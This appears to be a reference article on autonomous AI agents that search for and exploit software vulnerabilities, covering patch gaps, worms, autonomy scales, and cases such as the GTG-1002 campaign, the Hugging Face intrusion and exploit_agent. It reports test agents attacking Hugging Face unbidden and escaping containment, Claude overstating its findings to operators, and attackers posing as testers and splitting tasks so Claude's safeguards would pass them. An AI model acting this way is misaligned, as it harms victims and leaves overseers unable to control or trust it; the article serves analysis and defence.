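# Security risks of autonomous software agents that search for vulnerabilities without human direction

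## Background: software flaws, attacks, worms and agents

Some programs can search other software for weaknesses, choose how to exploit them and carry out an attack without human direction. Programs have been able to spread by themselves for decades. The Morris worm got loose in 1988, and its author could not stop it. Programs can now also work out an attack as they go. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do a growing share of that work for both defenders and attackers. Most of the vocabulary comes from ordinary computer security and predates these models.

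### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. For example, a router that still has its factory password is vulnerable even if its code is correct. The definition used by NIST, the American standards institute, also covers weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls, and flaws that someone triggers by accident.

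An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that makes use of a vulnerability. A few ordinary commands in the right order can be enough, so the lecture notes in Brooklyn College's *Information Security* are slightly too narrow in defining an exploit as a tool. A patch is the correction that the software's maker, or vendor, publishes.

Software flaws are very common, but few are known to have been used in attacks. Microsoft fixed 1,093 vulnerabilities in November 2026, up from an average of about 100 a month a year earlier, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). The company partly credits AI with finding them. Across all vendors, some 95,000 flaws had received a number in the public catalogue by that point in the year. Over the same months, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added only 217 to its list of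 flaws that attackers have used. That is about one for every 440 catalogued, which probably understates exploitation because CISA lists only what it has confirmed. Using data from the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, counted 884 flaws with first evidence of use in 2025.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor does not yet know of or has not fixed. An n-day is public and has a fix, but many people have not installed it (the n stands for the number of days since the flaw became public). Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that n-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the fix helps attackers find the flaw. An attacker can compare the program before and after the update to see what changed, then work out what mistake the change corrects. The patch gap is the time between a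 fix's publication and its installation, during which users run software with a flaw that anyone can study.

For a long time the gap was survivable because this comparison required scarce experts and a lot of patience. WannaCry, a worm that locked people's files and demanded money, struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft had published the fix. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested the company's models and found that the strongest could turn some Windows patches into working exploits within hours, which speeds up what had been the slowest part of an attack. An attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, so a break-in may still take longer.

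Installation has not kept up. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* points to the homely reason, which is that many institutions fit updates around meetings and maintenance windows. The measurements disagree about how bad this is:

- Microsoft's diagnostic data for August 2026, as OKDiario's *Más de 1.100 fallos en un solo parche de Windows* (2026) relays them, come from a sample of companies. Fewer than half of the devices had the patch after two weeks, and about one in four still lacked it after four.
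- Verizon's yearly study of breaches gives a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list.
- The ratings firm Moody's arrived at a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers already use, as Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reported.

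The three figures come from different samples, so they don't establish a trend. Even by the most favorable figure, a large share of machines remain vulnerable for weeks.

Faster patching does nothing against a zero-day, but Garrity's data suggest that the patch gap still matters for most exploited flaws. Attackers had used 28.96% of known exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, which leaves roughly seven in ten for afterwards. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual review (Kutscher, 2026), gives a widely quoted estimated mean of minus seven days from patch to exploitation, so on average the attack comes first. The two datasets differ, but that mean could be negative even if most exploitation came after the fix, because a handful of flaws that attackers used in secret for months would pull it below zero.

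### Five steps of an intrusion

Exploits account for only some intrusions. Mandiant traced 32% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 to an exploit and 11% to a phone call that tricked somebody. Whatever the method of entry, an intruder's steps are much the same: find a machine, find a weakness, get in, gain higher privileges, and then act or copy itself to other machines.

Dunmore Joinery, an invented firm, has fourteen staff and one server. Pat comes in on the first Monday of each month to look after the computers.

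The server is reachable from the internet because the sales staff like to check orders from customers' kitchens. The first step of the attack is to find it, which anyone can do by trying enough addresses. The attacker has never heard of Dunmore and wasn't looking for joiners in particular.

The attacker can tell from the server's answer which remote-access program it runs, and which version. The maker published a fix for that version nineteen days ago, but Pat has not been in since to install it, so the server is still vulnerable. The attacker now sends a request that the old version handles wrongly, and the program starts running commands from outside, which gives the attacker access to the server.

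Every account on a computer has privileges, meaning the things it may do. So far the intruder has only those of the remote-access program, which can show order forms but cannot open the payroll or delete the backups. The attacker could take control of the whole machine by exploiting a second flaw, this one in the operating system, or by using the administrator's password, which Pat keeps in a text file.

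The last step depends on what the attacker wants. One attacker would copy the customer list, lock the drawings and demand money. Another would avoid doing anything Dunmore could notice and would use the server to look for the next machine to attack, where the sequence starts again.

Real flaws are spread unevenly over these steps. Of the 1,093 flaws that Microsoft fixed in November 2026, 535 help an attacker who is already inside a system gain higher privileges. Krebs on Security counts 63 as critical, meaning that an attacker can use them to take over a Windows system with little or no help from its user. Different attackers can also carry out different steps. Kutscher describes gangs that break in and then pass the victim to another gang. The median handover took more than eight hours in 2022 but 22 seconds in 2025, because the first gang now often installs the second one's tools during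 the break-in. Kutscher attributes the change to this preparation, without mentioning AI, so a fast attack does not necessarily involve AI.

### Viruses, worms and botnets

People use "virus" for almost any hostile program, but the older distinction between viruses and worms is useful. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, defines a virus as code that adds itself to other programs and cannot run until somebody runs one of them. A worm runs independently and sends a fully working copy of itself to other machines. At Dunmore, a virus would sit inside a file until an employee opened it, whereas a worm would carry out all five steps without an employee's help and then repeat them from the server in the cupboard.

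The word "worm" comes from John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. The first programs called worms were harmless ones that researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory built to move between machines and do useful work. Some people therefore wanted to keep "worm" for benign programs and call destructive ones viruses. Spafford rejected this because intent and effect are often hard to judge, and named the programs by how they spread. His rule also works for software that spreads without anyone intending it to.

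A botnet is a set of infected machines under one operator's control. The term applies whether the machines were infected by a worm, a malicious email attachment or some other means. To control them, the operator needs a command channel, a route by which the machines receive orders or updates. In the simplest arrangement, each machine periodically visits a certain internet address and follows the instructions it finds there.

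The operator can use the channel to change targets, repair mistakes in the program or tell it to stop. Defenders who discover the channel can block its address or take it over. If a worm has no channel, defenders have nothing to block and its author cannot stop it. Defenders shut out the operator of Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, but the infection stayed on the machines. Security specialists call this containment, which means keeping a program from spreading further or doing more harm. Eradication means removing the program from the machines that already have it.

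### Scanners, agents and harnesses

Software could find weaknesses without supervision long before language models existed. A scanner works through a fixed list of checks. If pointed at Dunmore, it would read the version number of the remote-access program, match it to an entry in its list and print a warning. It would miss Pat's text file unless somebody had written a check for that sort of file. Repeated scans normally give the same result unless the server or the list changes.

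An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly picks an action, receives the result and picks the next. The model on its own only produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around it that carries out the actions, returns the results and supplies any tools, memory and working routine the agent has. The Windows harness that Xiao and colleagues built was deliberately small. It gave the model a text editor, a shell (a window for typed commands) and a live Windows machine to attack, plus a few scripts that ran the model's code there and reported whether the machine had crashed. The model wrote code, read the crash report, changed the code and tried again. It had no network access, so it could not carry out the first of the five steps, but the same model in a harness with an internet connection could search for machines.

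An agent can investigate things that aren't on a predefined list and use what it learns in one step to guide the next. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) singled out this ability to chain together the parts of an attack as the new development. But an agent is less predictable than a scanner. Xiao and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, 50 tries at each of 18 flaws in the Firefox browser. It triggered seven of them every time, while Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model, did so for only one. One failed attempt by an agent is therefore weak evidence that the next will fail.

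Software is an agent rather than a scanner if it chooses its next step based on what it has just seen. Product names don't show which of the two a tool is. Microsoft looks for flaws in Windows with MDASH, which Punto Informatico's *Windows 11* calls a scanner even though it consists of more than 100 agents. Engineers check the code that the models write and make the final decision.

### Hosted and open-weight models

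Where the model runs determines who can stop it. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and the harness exchanges text with it over the internet. The provider can inspect requests, refuse them, close the account or withdraw the model, and an agent that depends on the model stops when the replies stop. The provider cannot undo what the agent has already done. An exploit that the model wrote last week still works after the account closes, and an intruder's way into Dunmore stays open. A provider also cannot easily tell an attacker from a tester whom the firm has hired, since both may make exactly the same requests.

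These controls are partly outside the model, which affects how to interpret test results. Xiao and colleagues switched the safeguards off before testing Anthropic's public models, so their counts measure what the models can do and are little guide to what an ordinary customer would get.

An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The developer cannot recall the copies or cut off a user by closing an account, and users can train away whatever refusals the developer built in. The largest models need expensive machines, so many people rent them from a hosting company, which can shut off access even though the developer still cannot.

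A provider's ability to cut off access to its models is more useful the further the free alternatives lag behind. Poireault reports that open-weight models trail the best ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. An attacker may not need the best model, however. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, write that a cheap open-weight model did the work in a campaign that began on 31 August 2026 and compromised 395 organisations. Their article appeared in a venture-capital firm's newsletter, but the count comes from an investigation by the security company GreyNoise. If both reports are right, restricting the strongest hosted models delays criminals by some months but does not stop them.

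### Three open questions

Suppose an agent picked Dunmore's server, read its version number and decided to target the backups on its own while its owner slept. Is the firm worse off than if a person had approved each step the same agent took, and if so, by how much?

Autonomy and capability often occur together, but answering that question requires separating them. Autonomy is the share of an operation's decisions that no person makes or approves. Capability is what a system can do successfully, whoever directs it. Because an unskilled program can run entirely unsupervised and a very skilled one can require approval at every step, the damage could depend on either property.

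In the fifth step, the program copies itself onward, and Dunmore is no longer the only one affected. Defenders have been learning to contain worms since 1988, but nearly all of those worms carried a fixed set of attacks. The remaining question is how much of what defenders learned still applies when the program can devise a new attack for each machine.

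## Autonomy: which decisions are left to the machine

An attack on a server like Dunmore's involves a series of decisions, and a person can keep some of them while leaving the rest to a program. Five questions cover the decisions that matter most:

1. Who sets the aim, such as stealing money or passing a test?
2. Who picks the targets?
3. Who finds the weakness?
4. Who approves each action before it happens?
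5. Who can still stop the operation once it is running?

One attacker might choose Dunmore as the target and let an agent find a way in. Another might find the flaw in the remote-access program himself and let a simple script try it on every address in the country. Each has left a different decision to the machine, so it makes little sense to ask which attack is "autonomous". Describing an attack's autonomy takes five answers, and reducing them to a yes or no loses most of the information.

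The third question overlaps with capability, because finding a weakness takes skill, but it concerns only who found the weakness. If a person supplies a ready-made exploit, the answer is that person, however well the program uses it. The fifth question is about the power to shut the program off, which someone may hold but never use, and which does little good while that person is asleep or hasn't noticed that anything is running.

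### Published scales of autonomy

Researchers usually measure autonomy in levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role that remains for the user. At level 1 the user is an operator, who makes the plans and calls on the agent for help. The user becomes a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3, where the agent leads but asks for advice. At level 4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs permission. At level 5 the user is an observer, whose only control is an emergency off switch. To show that the level is a design choice, the paper describes how one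 agent, with the same model, tools and request, would work at all five.

The proposed test fits this idea less well. The agent first tries a task alone. If it fails, the user gives it more and more help until it succeeds, and the least help that works determines its autonomy level. A more skilled agent needs less help, so the test partly measures capability, which the scale was meant to leave out.

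The scale also suits attacks poorly because Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI. An agent that asked a second agent for permission at every step would count as barely autonomous even if no person knew that either was running. Attackers build systems in which agents take orders from a coordinating program, so only people should count as users when the scale is applied to attacks. The top of the scale is also too low to cover the Morris worm, which had no off switch, because somebody still has one at level 5.

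*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) ranks security tools from 0 to 5 according to whether they plan, scan, exploit and mitigate (repair a flaw or limit the damage). A "semi-automated" tool at level 3 does everything except mitigate. Read literally, the definition would keep most attack programs at level 3 even if nobody supervised them, because attackers rarely want to repair flaws. The scale mostly records what a tool can do, which is closer to capability than to autonomy.

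Level numbers from different scales are not comparable, so a level number means little without the name of its scale. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) places 39 of 47 offensive systems (83%) at its level 3, where they largely run without human approval, whereas an agent at Feng and colleagues' level 3 still consults its user. The names of the levels also conflict. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales and shows that the "consultant" is the AI at level 2 of one and the user at level 3 of another. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts three incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models at level 2, but on a scale for loss of control.

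The survey's 83% is also a figure for research systems, which often run in sandboxes, sealed test environments where an agent's mistakes do no harm. The 35 defensive systems in the same survey mostly have lower levels of autonomy and keep a person in charge of approvals. This is unsurprising, because a mistake can take down the defender's own server.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) comes closest to a profile. It sets a maximum level of autonomy for each class of action, so one system might scan freely but need permission to change anything. It also separates the operator, who approves individual actions, from the supervisor, who decides which actions need approval. SANS, a security-training organisation, gives defenders similar advice and suggests more autonomy for reversible actions, such as quarantining a suspicious email rather than deleting it. Both schemes assume that a legitimate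 owner has chosen the targets and can switch the system off, but both assumptions are in doubt when the system is used for attacks.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

A campaign from September 2025 is harder to classify because people and the model each did much of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

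The attackers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in their own harness. The harness split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, gave them to separate instances of Claude and tracked the results. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source software for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

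People entered the targets. They also approved the step from scouting to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to move through a network, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic's account is not quite consistent about the credentials. In a later passage, people only review them and authorise access to particularly sensitive systems. An Ars Technica article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, reports four to six critical decision points. Between those points, Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, worked out which credentials opened which systems, and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value.

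Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. It bases these estimates on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity. At its peak the system kept up several operations a second, too fast for a person typing commands. But an ordinary scanner is just as fast, so speed alone can't establish whether people or Claude made the decisions.

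The percentage also depends on what one counts. In Anthropic's first worked example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes. If the shortest times in each example go together, and the longest times do too, people supplied about 3 to 5% of the working time, which makes the campaign almost entirely autonomous by that measure. But people made most of the major decisions, since they chose the victims and could have refused at each major step.

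A few minutes of review may not amount to much supervision. Feng and colleagues raise the problem of users who rubber-stamp an agent's output, and nobody can redo four hours of analysis in ten minutes. These attackers did have a reason to look closely, because Claude reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. They had to check every claimed result, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic does not say whether the 10 to 20% includes that checking.

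DeepLearning.AI's *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that some independent researchers thought agents of the time could not do what Anthropic described. It adds that a few successes among dozens of attempts hardly suggest a dangerous new capability, and that Anthropic published too little detail for a full evaluation. According to an article on the website Nspirement, many people in the industry also found the AI's actual role unclear, which is the objection most relevant to the word "autonomous".

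The low success rate is a point about capability. The break-ins of 2026 have made the doubt about what agents can do much less convincing. The lack of detail is still a good objection. Anthropic released no log or tally of decisions that would let anyone else recompute its estimate of 80 to 90%, and it also sells the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, repeats the estimate and still finds no report of a general-purpose AI system conducting a real-world attack from start to finish. Later events have made that finding out of date, but it still describes GTG-1002 fairly.

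In the following months, a lone attacker breached nine Mexican government agencies. Claude Code generated and ran about three-quarters of the commands on the compromised computers, according to a study by the security company Check Point that The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* describes. That share is lower than GTG-1002's 80 to 90%, but it measures commands rather than "tactical work". The attacker also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analyse the stolen data and identify the next targets. The GTG-1002 operators kept that decision for themselves, so the Mexican attack was more autonomous on the second question.

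### A public ledger of reported attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger, lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which the attackers used or may have used AI. It classes 25 as attacks that the AI ran on its own and 67 as semi-autonomous. In the other 197, AI assisted a person.

The ledger also grades each entry by its evidence:

- "Confirmed" (146 entries) means that the model's provider, the victim, a government or the primary investigator states that AI played a part and has evidence, such as the provider's records or recovered prompts.
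- "Strong" (110) means that a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces like comments in the code.
- "Suspected" (33) covers thin or second-hand evidence, and cases that rest on the attacker's own claim.

These grades concern whether the attackers used AI at all. An entry could have conclusive proof that a model wrote the exploit but much weaker evidence that nobody supervised the model.

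Dividing 25 by 289 gives about 9%, but that is not the share of AI attacks that run unsupervised. Many of the 197 assisted attacks have nothing to do with software flaws, including early entries such as a cloned voice in a fake kidnapping and a deepfake video call to the engineering firm Arup. Excluding these would raise the autonomous share. The ledger also counts each operation once, whatever its size, so a campaign against 30 organisations counts as much as one fraudulent phone call.

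The compilers point out that the count omits attacks that nobody wrote up. Some kinds of attack are more likely to be omitted than others. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own hardware leaves no records with any provider. Attacks without human involvement, on the other hand, attract press coverage and are useful in advertising. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* announces the threat in one paragraph and lists the company's security products in the next. Only 57 of the 289 entries have two or more independent publishers.

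The ledger shows a steep rise in attacks that AI ran entirely or in substantial part, from none of the 27 listed for 2024 to 13 of the 80 for 2025 and 79 of the 177 for 2026. Some of that increase is probably real, because the models improved a great deal over the period. But the numbers would also rise if investigators got better at spotting agents or more eager to report them, and the ledger gives no way to separate these causes.

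### Old worms and new agents compared

The five questions apply equally well to programs that predate language models. The table compares GTG-1002 with the two best-known worms and two cases from 2026. The first 2026 case is exploit_agent, a system for turning newly published patches into attacks. Google found it on an exposed server (Help Net Security, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026). The second is the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing (Sharma, *From chatbots to hackers*, 2026).

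| | Who sets the aim? | Who picks the targets? | Who finds the weakness? | Who approves each action? | Who can still stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm (1988) | Its author | The program, largely from addresses on infected machines | Its author, in advance | Nobody | Not its author; administrators, machine by machine |
| Conficker (2008) | Its operators | The program, largely at random | Its authors, in advance | Nobody | Its operators, while they have a working command channel |
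| GTG-1002 (2025) | The operators | The operators | Claude | The operators, at a few major steps | The operators; Anthropic, by closing accounts |
| Hugging Face intrusion (2026) | OpenAI's testers | The agents | The agents | Nobody | OpenAI, once it notices |
| exploit_agent (2026) | Its operator | Probably the operator, at least in broad terms | The system, from patches | Nobody, according to Google | Its operator; model providers, in part |

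The target entry for exploit_agent is the least certain. Google inferred from data about the victims that the operator was interested in French websites, but this does not show who picked the individual sites.

Autonomy has not simply increased over time. The Morris worm picked its own targets, needed no approval and had no off switch, so on three of the five questions it was at least as autonomous as anything in the table from 2026. People still made four of the five decisions in GTG-1002, 37 years later. The clearest change is that the program found the weakness in all three newer cases, while both worms used weaknesses their authors had found.

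Target selection has changed in a subtler way. The Morris worm chose its own targets by trying whatever addresses it came across, while a more recent agent compared its options to find the targets most worth attacking. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes the agent's recovered log. After a single human prompt, the agent found only 84 live installations of one product, judged that probably none was exploitable, and surveyed ten product families for something more widespread.

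### "No human in the loop"

Several attacks have been described as the first to run with little or no human involvement. Anthropic called GTG-1002 the first documented large-scale attack to run mostly without human intervention. The security firm Sysdig announced the first "agentic ransomware", an extortion attack that it named JadePuffer. SANS cites a paper that calls the Hugging Face intrusion, which lasted about four days, the first publicly documented case of a fully autonomous attack. In November 2026, Google said that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time".

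*Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses "in the loop" to mean that the machine prepares an action and waits for a person to approve it. In this sense, "no human in the loop" answers only the fourth question, and it was already true of the Morris worm in 1988.

A person is almost always involved at some point, though readers are likely to take "without human direction" to mean that no one was. The JadePuffer agent broke into a server, stole credentials, encrypted files and wrote its own ransom note. A person had to start the attack, according to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, although coverage described it as free of any human oversight. The configuration file for exploit_agent contains a note on where to enter API keys, the codes that give a program access to a hosted model, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the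 first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Somebody had to obtain those keys, enter them and start the program.

Whether Google calls an attack autonomous depends on which part of the attack it is describing. In September 2026 its analysts described a campaign in which an agent managed the scanning and fixed problems "without manual intervention". In the same report, they said they had not yet seen fully autonomous pipelines in real attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In its November report, Google claims full automation for finding and exploiting flaws. Yet it expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to emerge only in the next three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Otto's description of an attack run "end-to-end" by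 AI therefore goes further than the evidence. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google does not explicitly establish that an exploit from the system led to the stolen data on the server.

The Hugging Face intrusion is the hardest case for the rule that somebody built, aimed and started the system. According to an interview from the VCU Wilder School, OpenAI's testers supplied the objectives, computing power, tools and environment. But they had aimed the agents at a set of exercises, and nobody told the agents to go after Hugging Face. Richard Werner, a consultant at the security company Trend Micro, argues in TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch* that OpenAI is still accountable for three decisions: building the system, testing it with reduced constraints and failing to contain it. The first two were clearly decisions, but it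 is odd to call a failure to contain the system one.

Two narrower terms avoid most of this confusion. An unattended attack is one that a person sets up and starts, and that then runs without further human decisions. The Morris worm fits this definition, and so does exploit_agent if Google is right, but GTG-1002 does not. An unassigned target is a system that an agent attacks without being told to, as happened to Hugging Face.

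## Capability: how agents find and use flaws, and how well

How far an attack gets without human direction depends on the routine the agent follows and how well its model carries it out. Most of these agents share a fairly simple routine.

### The search loop

An agent looking for a flaw gathers observations, guesses at a weakness, tests the guess, and keeps or drops it depending on the result. Suppose a company emails each customer a link to their order, and an agent has the link to order 1041. The agent sees that the address ends in the order number. It guesses that the server checks whether an order exists but not who is requesting it, and tests this by requesting order 1040. If the server returns another customer's order, the agent has found a vulnerability. If the server requires a password, the agent drops the guess and tries something else.

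*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran this loop on real software. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed environment with no internet connection. There they started Claude Code with Mythos Preview and gave it a paragraph that amounted to "please find a security vulnerability in this program". The model read the code, guessed at flaws and ran the program to check, adding debugging code as needed. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a bug, with a demonstration.

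The harness was simple. The model first ranked every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Each agent then got a different file, so that hundreds of copies didn't all find the same flaw. At the end, another agent checked whether each reported bug was real and worth attention. An adaptive worm, which works out an attack for each machine it reaches, needs a similar process.

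Searching for vulnerabilities suits a machine because a test often shows immediately whether a guess was right. Most of the bugs that Carlini and colleagues discuss are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't touch. AddressSanitizer detects these errors as they happen, so the agent doesn't have to judge for itself whether an error occurred. Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 bugs that the earlier model Opus 4.6 had found, and all were real.

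Because tests are cheap, an agent can also be wrong most of the time and still be useful. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen bugs. One was 27 years old and would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

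The perfect score on Firefox is little evidence of how well agents handle flaws that produce no error. Carlini and colleagues chose memory errors partly because they are easy to verify. A login page that admits the wrong person keeps running, so an agent has to infer from the page's purpose that this should not have happened, and it can get that wrong.

Long attacks add another difficulty, because a model can take in only so much text at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) covers runs of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Runs that long need "context compaction", in which the harness replaces the earlier history with a summary. If the summary omits a password, the agent loses it unless it finds the password again.

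An agent may also drop a real vulnerability because its test code contains a mistake, which makes the test fail even though the agent's guess was correct. The opposite error is a false finding, such as the credentials that Claude reported to the GTG-1002 operators, which did not work.

### Source code, live systems and published fixes

An agent with the source code can run its own copy of the program any number of times without anyone noticing. Before language models, the main automatic way to test such a copy was fuzzing, which feeds a program millions of random inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing has found many bugs and is still heavily used, but it finds a bug only if one of the inputs happens to trigger it.

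Mythos Preview read the code of FFmpeg, a program that nearly every major video service relies on, and found a flaw that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices and records which slice each part of the picture belongs to. It used the number 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". Real video has only a handful of slices per frame, but a frame with 65,536 would contain a genuine slice with that number, causing FFmpeg to write outside its own memory. Random files are very unlikely to contain such a frame, but a reader of the code can see that a genuine slice might have the same number as the marker. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the flaw critical and think it would be hard to exploit.

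An agent probing someone else's live server for an attacker usually has neither the source code nor AddressSanitizer. It sees only the server's replies, and the server may log each request. A blank page could mean that the server refused the request, the requested order doesn't exist, or the agent made a typing error. Even owners struggle to judge a system from outside. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that after an emergency fix to the PHP programming language in October 2026, Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 complained that version numbers were unreliable and that external scans misled "in both directions".

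Attackers are already using agents on live systems. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Google's analysts had seen several groups use open-source testing frameworks against victims. These frameworks could find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and adjust their tactics to the responses they received. They also left many traces, which made them easier to detect.

A published fix makes an agent's search much shorter because it reveals that a flaw exists and roughly where it is. No one searching OpenBSD could assume they had that information. According to Google, exploit_agent used published fixes in this way against popular web applications.

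### Claimed and confirmed findings

Companies that build models have published most of the evidence on what agents can find, and some of it is easier to check than the rest. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, developed an agent called Big Sleep with Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team. Google cites Big Sleep in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* as proof that AI can help defenders, but doesn't say how many flaws the agent has found. This supports little beyond the claim that Google uses the agent.

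Anthropic has published far more detail about Mythos Preview. The company gave about 50 partners early access so they could fix their software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, says the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. The table shows what happened to those 6,202.

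| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking and Anthropic did a little. They found that 90.6% of the reports they examined described real flaws, which is impressive for software that people have been auditing for years. But only 62.4% described flaws that were both real and as serious as the model had rated them. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that their contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. That figure now looks too high, because in the larger sample nearly a third of the real flaws were less serious than the model had rated them.

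Anthropic multiplies the 62.4% by all 6,202 reports and projects nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The projection is reasonable if the unchecked reports are about as good as the checked ones. The count of 1,094 confirmed flaws doesn't depend on that assumption, so it is the better number to quote.

Fixes also confirm that flaws are real, since maintainers have little reason to repair something that isn't broken. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox after testing it with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. The open-source projects moved more slowly. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, some of them on the model's rating alone, and they had patched 75. The low number reflects the maintainers' workload more than the quality of the reports. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average,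 most of the usual 90-day disclosure period remained, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. They were also sorting through a large number of poor AI-written bug reports from other people.

Anthropic has published cryptographic hashes, or fingerprints, of unpublished documents about flaws it can't yet describe. Once the documents are released, readers can use the hashes to check that the company had them when it said it did. Until then, the hashes don't show that the claims in the documents are correct.

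The first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI became public in May 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a script that bypasses two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular web-based tool for administering computers. An attacker still needed a valid password. The flaw was an exception the tool's developer had written into the code, which trusted something it shouldn't have. Because this didn't cause a crash, a fuzzer would probably have missed it.

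Google has "high confidence" that a model helped both find the flaw and write the exploit. Most of its published evidence concerns the exploit script, which had many tutorial-style explanations, a textbook layout and a made-up severity score. These features are consistent with a model having written the script, but it would look much the same if a person had found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google also argues that language models are good at noticing this kind of faulty exception, which makes AI discovery plausible but doesn't show that it happened. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls it the first confirmed case, which is a stronger claim than Google's "we believe".

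The criminals had planned to use the exploit on a large scale. Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first and alerting the vendor. SiliconANGLE adds that errors in the criminals' implementation probably also interfered with the plan.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

After finding a flaw, an attacker has to build an exploit that uses it to gain control, which is often harder. Mythos Preview found a flaw that let a program inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) write to the memory of the real computer underneath, but the model could not produce a working exploit for it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to build the pieces of an exploit and join them into a complete attack.

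Two of the company's experiments show how quickly that skill improved. Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to turn known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the test.

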